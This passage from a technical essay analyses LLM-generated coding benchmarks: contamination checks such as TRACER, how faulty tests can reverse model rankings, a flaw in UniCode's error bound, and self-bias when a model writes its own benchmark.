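| New wording, same solution | 0% | 5.4% |
| Similar wording, new solution | 11.8% | 45.9% |

At these rates, a model that solved 40% of the original BigCodeBench tasks would solve about 38% after they were reworded but only 22% after their logic was changed. Added difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Models seem to have trouble when a familiar-looking task needs a different solution.

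If a model does worse after a task's logic is changed and its answer resembles the old solution, that doesn't prove the original task was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on some BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others. Their measure, which combines the drop in performance with the similarity to the old solution, rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The model hadn't seen the test tasks during this extra training, so it must have learned a general tendency to reuse familiar solutions.

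Larger models often adapted better, especially on easy tasks. Llama 3.1 70B lost none of its MBPP+ score but 37% of its BigCodeBench score. These models date from 2024, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current models.

#### Are some of them broken?

Faulty problems probably explain only a small part of UniCode's drop. If the error rates from UniCode's expert review and test evaluation applied to the 132 new problems, a model that solved every problem would score about 93%. For faults alone to lower a model's score from 90% to 59%, about a third of the problems would have to be impossible to pass. Faults could matter more for the joined problems, since their statements and solutions are more complicated.

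Some models' scores held up when UniCode changed only the story. This suggests that general faults in the generator didn't cause the whole drop, and that these models didn't need the original wording. Changing the story can expose a model that memorized the text, but a correct program doesn't show that the model worked out the solution itself, since it could have remembered the method from training and applied it to the new story.

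### Does agreement with LiveCodeBench show that a benchmark is clean?

Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.9 between models' UniCode and LiveCodeBench scores, which they see as evidence that UniCode is robust against contamination. But a high correlation shows only that models with higher scores on one benchmark tend to have higher scores on the other. If contamination added 10 points to every model's UniCode score, the correlation wouldn't change.

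The correlation between two benchmarks would barely change even if only one model had an unfair advantage. Suppose five models score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% on a clean benchmark. If the middle model scores 60% on another benchmark and the others score the same, the correlation is still 0.98. The models tested on UniCode score from 5.5% to 70.3%. With such large differences in ability, scores on most reasonable coding benchmarks would correlate strongly.

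The correlation is better evidence that UniCode measures a similar skill to LiveCodeBench than it is evidence about contamination. A more useful check for contamination would be to look for individual models that do unexpectedly well on one of the two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues did this kind of check with DyCodeEval by plotting models' scores on original problems against their scores on retold ones. Most models fell close to a line, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the originals than the line predicted for both HumanEval and MBPP. It may have seen the original problems in training, or it may be unusually sensitive to the longer statements in the retold ones.

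### What happens after a generated set is published?

Once a generated benchmark is online, its problems can enter training data just as any other benchmark's can, so its publication date matters as much as a contest date does for LiveCodeBench. AutoCodeBench and UniCode both date from 2025, so models with 2026 training cutoffs may have been trained on any of their problems that were online before the cutoff.

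Training data can also contain similar problems written independently of the published set. Developers use language models to write training problems, as Wu and colleagues did for X-Coder, and many generators start from the same public contest problems. If two models are each asked to change one condition in a problem about increasing subsequences, both may well choose to allow equal numbers. A benchmark can therefore contain a problem that is already in a training set, even if neither team has seen the other's work.

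Training on other problems from the same generator may help too. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a language model writes from trees of facts. They trained Olmo 3 on new stories made from half of the 250 mysteries. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the half not used in training. On a separate set of detective puzzles it stayed at about 28%, close to guessing, so that comparison gave little evidence about whether its reasoning had improved.

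They then tried a more realistic mixture, based on their estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given MBPP problem. For each mystery in one half, they included four equivalents in a training set of 10,000 examples, for a total of 500 equivalents. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than they did after training without these equivalents. For Olmo 3, the advantage appeared only late in training and was partly due to a drop in the comparison model's score.

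The experiment on MuSR, a generated benchmark, suggests that a model can gain from learning how a generator builds its problems, even without seeing the ones in the test. Publishing both the generator and its prompts makes such training easier. However, MuSR isn't a coding test, and the MBPP results were less clear.

#### Should builders regenerate the problems or keep them private?

A builder can generate a new set for each evaluation, so that no model has trained on its exact text. Chen and colleagues generated ten versions of their benchmark and found that pass@1 varied little between them. But each new set can contain new errors. When Chen and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of consistent retellings fell from 95% to 83%. If each set also needs human review, frequent regeneration becomes expensive. All the models in a comparison should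 take the same version, or small differences between sets may look like differences in skill.

The builder of a private set of generated problems needs to check them only once and can use them to compare models released months apart. But the set has the same drawbacks as a private LiveCodeBench set, and keeping it private protects only the parts of each problem that are new. If a problem retells one from HumanEval, the new story stays hidden, but the solution has been public since 2021.

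Regenerating the stories is more useful for retold problems than keeping them private, because there is little else to hide. Problems with new solutions take much more work to check, so it makes more sense to keep a reviewed set private while it is in use. The builder can publish the set when a replacement is ready, so that others can check the old results.

### Can anyone check whether a problem is new?

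If the training data are available, a builder can search them for related tasks. Di and colleagues designed TRACER for this, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites all the task descriptions in the same format.
2. A similarity score removes pairs that are clearly unrelated and accepts those that are almost identical.
3. A language model compares the remaining pairs and decides whether they are the same task, a minor variation, different tasks with the same main idea, or unrelated.
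4. A final check removes trivial tasks.

With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER found 91% of the related pairs in a hand-labelled test, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were related. The older methods missed far more related pairs. The second step cut the cost of the search from about $1,636 to $129.

The test covered three benchmarks and three training sets that language models had helped write, so it is relevant to similar generators. Just under half of the 540 test pairs were related, but that isn't a contamination rate, because Di and colleagues chose only pairs with fairly similar descriptions. For the same reason, TRACER may find less than 91% of all related pairs. The parcel problem and the subsequence problem share so little wording that filtering by similarity score might remove them before the language model could compare them. Even among the chosen pairs, about half of TRACER's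 mistakes came from missing the main idea of the solution.

When the training data are secret, researchers have to look for signs of memorization in a model's behaviour. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) estimates memorization in eight code models by making small changes to their prompts and measuring how much the results change. The models generalized best when summarizing code and had more trouble with writing tests and with repairs that depended on the surrounding code. However, a model can be sensitive to small changes without having memorized the task, as the BigCodeBench experiments suggest.

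Before releasing a benchmark, its builders can run TRACER on public training sets and contest archives and remove any problems that have a match there. This can catch problems that were never new, but it won't find equivalent problems in a company's private data.

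## Do faulty tests and the choice of generator change which model ranks first?

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so errors that lower every score matter less than errors that change the ranking. Faulty tests that misjudge every model's programs at the same rates shrink the gaps between scores but keep the models in the same order. The wrong model can rank first if the tests reject more of one model's correct programs than another's, or accept more of one model's wrong programs than another's. When a language model writes the benchmark, the model most likely to benefit from these errors is the one that wrote it.

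### What do equal error rates do to a gap?

The earlier formula for the measured share of correct programs also gives a model's observed score, with p now standing for the share of problems that the model truly solves. Rearranging it shows the effect of the false-accept rate a and the false-reject rate r:

$$\text{observed score} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-r)\,p$$

If two models face the same false-accept rate a and false-reject rate r, the observed gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − r. Zhou and colleagues measured 7.7% false accepts and 46.3% false rejects for CodeContests, which gives a multiplier of 0.46. For AutoCode, the multiplier is 0.82.

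| Tests | Model that solves 60% | Model that solves 50% | Observed gap | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points | 200 |
| AutoCode | 53.0% | 44.8% | 8.2 points | 290 |
| CodeContests | 35.3% | 30.7% | 4.6 points | 830 |

The last column shows roughly how many problems each model must attempt before the gap reaches two standard errors, if the models get separate sets of problems.

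The better model stays ahead in every row, and would with any tests whose two error rates add up to less than 100%. But a benchmark with CodeContests' error rates needs about four times as many problems as one with perfect tests to show the difference, and a model that solved every problem would score only 53.7% on it.

### How do unequal rates reverse a ranking?

Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems and model B solves 58%, and the tests never accept a wrong program. If the tests reject 10% of A's correct programs and 5% of B's, A scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 54.0% and B scores 0.58 × 0.95 = 55.1%, so B ranks first even though A solves more problems. With B's rate still at 5%, B ranks first whenever the tests reject more than about 8.2% of A's correct programs.

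For weak models, false accepts matter more because most of their programs are wrong. If two models solve 20% and 18% of problems, with false-accept rates of 2% and 5% and no false rejects, their observed scores are 21.6% and 22.1%, so the weaker model ranks first.

Ordinary test faults can lower one model's score more than another's. Suppose a problem asks for the longest non-decreasing subsequence itself, and the tests have no checker to accept correct answers that differ from the reference solution's. For the list 2 1 3, the reference solution prints 1 3. A model that breaks ties the same way passes, while one that prints 2 3 fails, although its answer is also correct. Tight time limits such as UniCode's can have a similar effect, because a model that prefers simple, slower methods will have more correct programs rejected than one that writes highly tuned code.

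### Does UniCode's proof show that errors are harmless?

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that UniCode contains errors and offer a proof that its scores are still reliable. They divide the problems into sound and broken ones. If b is the share of broken problems, p is a model's score on the sound ones and q is its score on the broken ones, then on average

$$\text{observed score} = (1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

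The observed score therefore differs from p by b times the distance between q and p, which is at most b. In their example, 6% of the problems are broken, and a model passes 80% of the sound problems and 50% of the broken ones. Its expected score is 78.2%, 1.8 points too low. Chance adds a further error that shrinks as the benchmark grows. They put the combined error at up to about 5.4 points for 500 problems and 2.6 points for 10,000. UniCode has 492 problems, so the 5.4-point figure is the relevant one.

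This is a statement about one model's score, and it doesn't guarantee that two models end up in the right order. For two models, the expected gap is

$$(1-b)(p_1-p_2) + b\,(q_1-q_2)$$

If 6% of the problems are broken, and the weaker model passes all of them while the stronger one passes none, the weaker model can make up a deficit of up to 6.4 points on the remaining problems. That is an extreme case, but when the models are close, a smaller difference in their results on the broken problems is enough to change which one ranks first.

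The limit of b holds even if models share mistakes, but shared mistakes make it harder to estimate q, which is needed to correct the score. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating it by measuring how often trivial or random programs pass. Such programs would almost never pass a problem whose reference solution treats "non-decreasing" as "strictly increasing", but a model that makes the same mistake would pass every time. The true q can therefore differ between models and be far higher than the estimate for some of them. Zheng and colleagues report that their brute-force filter reduced failures caused by shared mistakes from 18.7% to 5.2%.

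The proof is also useful only if b is small. UniCode's expert review suggests it is, but the review didn't cover every test. On existing problems, tests from the same generator accepted 14% of the wrong programs. If UniCode's own tests are similar and the false accepts are spread over many problems, far more than 6% of the problems have flawed tests, and a limit of b is too loose to help.

There is a mistake in the formula that Zheng and colleagues give for the case where b and q are known only roughly. Using their own example with b anywhere from 0 to 6%, it gives a lower limit of 80% for the true score and an upper limit of 78.2%. The formula overlooks the fact that broken problems which nobody can pass make the observed score too *low*. If s is the observed score and at most a share b of the problems is broken, a safe range is

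$$\frac{s-b}{1-b} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{s}{1-b}$$

At its high setting, o4-mini scored 70.3% on UniCode, the best result of the 2025 models tested, and GPT-5 came second with 67.7%. If up to 6% of the problems are broken, the scores on the remaining problems could range from 68.4% to 74.8% for o4-mini and from 65.6% to 72.0% for GPT-5, before allowing for chance. Because these ranges overlap, broken problems alone could explain o4-mini's first place. This possibility matters because o4-mini also helped write the benchmark.

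### Why would a model do better on its own benchmark?

*Self-bias* is the extra score a model gains on a benchmark that it wrote itself. A raw comparison can't measure it, since the model may simply have written an easy benchmark. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, deal with this by dividing the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They then compare this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on a human-written one:

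$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{\text{model's score}_{\text{own}}}{\text{average score}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{\text{model's score}_{\text{human}}}{\text{average score}_{\text{human}}}$$

If a model scores 60% on the human-written benchmark, where the average is 50%, its ratio is 1.2. If it scores 65% on its own benchmark, where the average is also 50%, its ratio is 1.3. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.1.

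The researchers had seven models write questions in mathematics and language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 5 and 3 percentage points when the average model scores 50%.

To find the causes, researchers had each model supply only one part of the benchmark at a time. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the human annotators when a different model had to reword or answer a model's questions.

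| What the tested model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answers were by far the largest cause. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so an error in an answer key it wrote lowers other models' scores but often raises its own.

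Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over a group of models, a model agrees with its own answer key at least as often as with a key from a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose one model answers a question with "3" 80% of the time and "2" otherwise, while another answers "3" 40% of the time and "2" otherwise. The first agrees with its own earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and the second 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, for an average of 60%. If the key comes from either model at random, the average agreement is 52%. The proof covers only the group average, so an individual model can still agree with a rival's key more often than with its own.

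The measure assumes that none of the models saw the human-written benchmark in training. A model that did gets too high a ratio on that benchmark, which hides its self-bias and makes the other models look more biased than they are. Yuan and colleagues found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and in four for language understanding.

Wrong reference answers should be less of a problem in coding benchmarks, because most of these benchmarks get the expected outputs by running programs. But a model that misinterprets a problem statement when writing those programs may well misinterpret it again when tested on that problem.

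### Can self-bias change the winner?

It did in a translation experiment. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a benchmark for translating into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model wrote 200 texts per language. All three then translated the texts, and the author of the benchmark graded the translations. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

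| Author of the benchmark | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | **1.22** | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | **1.12** |

Each author put itself first, so the three benchmarks have three different winners.

Some of each model's advantage on its own benchmark came from the grading. Claude ranked 0.55 places higher on its own benchmark than it did on average on the other two, but this gap fell to 0.09 when a separate scoring program graded the translations. The gap fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for Gemini, but only from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT. Coding benchmarks that run tests don't use a model to grade each answer, so the smaller gaps are a better guide to what could happen there.

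With only three models, the method probably exaggerates self-bias. Each model's comparison rank comes from the other two models, which are also biased towards themselves. When one of them ranks itself first, the other models rank lower.

The bias seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. In Bemba and Aymara, the models reused a narrow range of phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. The bias was much smaller when the original texts were in English. On open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude showed close to zero bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's bias was about 0.2 places in English, almost the same as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in both English and Korean as close to zero, which does not fit GPT-4.1's English result.

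Models write plenty of varied Python, so this kind of bias may be small in most coding benchmarks. It could be larger in rare programming languages, but the translation results are only indirect evidence for that.

### Is there self-bias in coding benchmarks?

The published tests on code found no clear self-bias, but some of them could have missed a large one. Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 104 new problems and compared six models' scores on them with their scores on problems attributed to o4-mini. Four of the six also have LiveCodeBench scores:

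| Model | LiveCodeBench | Problems by DeepSeek-R1 | Problems by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 74.2% | 70.2% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 61.6% | 56.6% |
| o3-mini | 63.0% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.2% | 41.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 14.6% | 13.0% |

The models rank in the same order on both generated sets. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.0 points higher on its own problems, but GPT-5, which wrote none of them, gained almost as much. o4-mini scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's problems than on its own.

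Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no significant self-bias, but their sample is too small to support much confidence in that. With 104 problems in one set and 492 in the other, the standard error of DeepSeek-R1's 5.0-point gain is about 5.3 points. The gain would have to exceed 10 points to stand out clearly from chance, but the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics would be only about 5 or 6 points at these scores.

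The correlation of 0.984 between the two sets adds little evidence about whether the choice of generator changes the ranking, for the same reason as UniCode's correlation with LiveCodeBench. The 0.984 would fall only to about 0.96 if DeepSeek-R1 gained another 10 points on its own problems and moved up to second place.

The second set may include problems written by DeepSeek-R1 as well as o4-mini. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have the same scores on it as on the main UniCode leaderboard, and both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini wrote problems for that benchmark. If the problems are the same, the comparison understates any advantage that DeepSeek-R1 has on problems it wrote.

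DeepSeek-R1 led o3-mini by 10.1 points on LiveCodeBench's human-written problems and by 10.6 on problems it generated itself, but by only 1.5 on problems generated by o4-mini. So if either generated set is biased, it may be o4-mini's, in favour of o3-mini, a related OpenAI model. But these gaps could also be due to chance, and LiveCodeBench has its own contamination issues.

#### AutoCodeBench's argument

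Chou and colleagues think AutoCodeBench probably favours DeepSeek models slightly. They used only DeepSeek models to build it, so that no other family would benefit. They also had a DeepSeek model remove the easy problems, which should put the family at a disadvantage because it discards the problems its models find easiest. They tracked the ranks of five models through the filtering stages. The only change was that o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3 after the easy problems were removed, and they conclude that the bias is minimal.

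But DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the problems before the first of these stages, so the comparison can show whether filtering added bias but not how much bias the problems had from the start. Measuring that would require problems written by people or by another model.

The filtering itself seems to have affected the models' scores fairly evenly. Removing problems that every model fails multiplies all scores by the same factor, so ratios are more useful here than point differences. After DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the problems, the five models' scores were 1.22 to 1.29 times as high as before, with the two DeepSeek models at 1.23 and 1.26.

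Claude Opus 4 came first on the final leaderboard, which rules out an overwhelming bias toward DeepSeek-R1, but a smaller one is still possible. DeepSeek-R1 ranked fifth among the models that reason before answering, and a score 2 points lower would have put it seventh.

#### A larger test

The best evidence on code comes from *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models fill in missing code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks from the same prompts. Automatic checks and human review left 1,800 tasks, about 600 from each generator. The researchers then tested nine newer models, six of them from the same companies as the three generators.

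They fitted a statistical model that used the tested model, the task's author, the programming language, task type and code length to predict whether a program would pass. They added a term for cases where the tested model and the task's author belonged to the same family. Its effect was small and not statistically significant.

With 600 tasks per author, a 5-point advantage for a single model would be about two standard errors, and combining six models makes the comparison more sensitive. A family advantage as large as the self-bias in mathematics would probably have shown up. But no model took a test it had written, so the result is better evidence about family advantages than about self-bias. Two people had also reviewed each task, which may have removed some of the wrong answers that cause most self-bias.

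Rankings on the three authors' tasks had correlations of at least 0.91, which is high but leaves room for some differences in order. For example, if one of nine models moves three places and the others keep their relative order, the correlation is 0.90.

### How can builders reduce the author's advantage?

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, pooling questions from several generators reduced self-bias more than correcting individual questions did. In mathematics, self-bias started at 0.12. Sharing topics between the generators, having them reword one another's questions and showing them one another's answers reduced it only to 0.10, while pooling the questions brought it down to 0.02. With three generators it was 0.031, and with seven it was 0.008.

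Most of the reduction in bias comes from using three models to write the questions, so that each wrote only a third of them. Giving more weight to question writers whose results agreed with the pooled results reduced the bias slightly further. This weighting relies on the pooled results being mostly right, so it can't correct a bias that most of the question writers share.

Pooling problems from several models also puts models that wrote none of them at a disadvantage. Suppose four models each write a quarter of a benchmark and score 8 points higher on their own quarter. Each gains 2 points overall, so the comparison among the four is fair, but a fifth model has a 2-point disadvantage against them.

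Zheng and colleagues used five generators to make a mixed version of UniCode. It ranked the five models they tested on it in the same order as the two single-generator sets did. DeepSeek-R1 led o3-mini by 4.4 points on the mixed version, compared with 1.5 and 10.6 points on the single-generator sets.

One option is to leave the models that wrote a benchmark out of its ranking. Removing o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from UniCode's leaderboard would put GPT-5 first. The translation experiment gives this approach some support. Gemini, GPT and Claude used their benchmarks to rank three smaller models that had written none of the texts, and all three produced the same order. However, the smaller models differed clearly in quality, so this was an easy test.

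Leaving out only the generator may not be enough, since GPT-5 and o4-mini come from the same company. Chou and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which makes model families less distinct.

A benchmark with problems written by several model families can instead score each model only on problems from other families. DevBench, for example, could score OpenAI's models on the roughly 1,200 tasks written by Claude and DeepSeek. Models from different families would then be tested on different problems, so their scores would need adjusting for difficulty, which the researchers' statistical model already does.

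To see whether faulty problems change the ranking, testers can have people check a random sample and compare the ranking on the valid problems with the ranking on the full benchmark. The sample has to be random because auditing only the problems that one model failed would favour that model. It also has to be large. A score of 68% on UniCode's 111 valid reviewed problems has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too imprecise to show whether a 2.6-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-5 is real.

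The problems that an audit rejects can give more direct evidence of self-bias. If a problem's expected answer is wrong, a model that passes has probably made the same mistake as the reference solution. If a test uses a name that the problem statement leaves out, the model that wrote the problem is more likely than others to guess it. AutoCodeBench has 1,133 problems in the six languages covered by human review, so a 12.4% error rate would mean about 140 invalid problems. If DeepSeek's models passed more of those than other models with similar scores on the valid problems, that would be strong evidence of self-bias.
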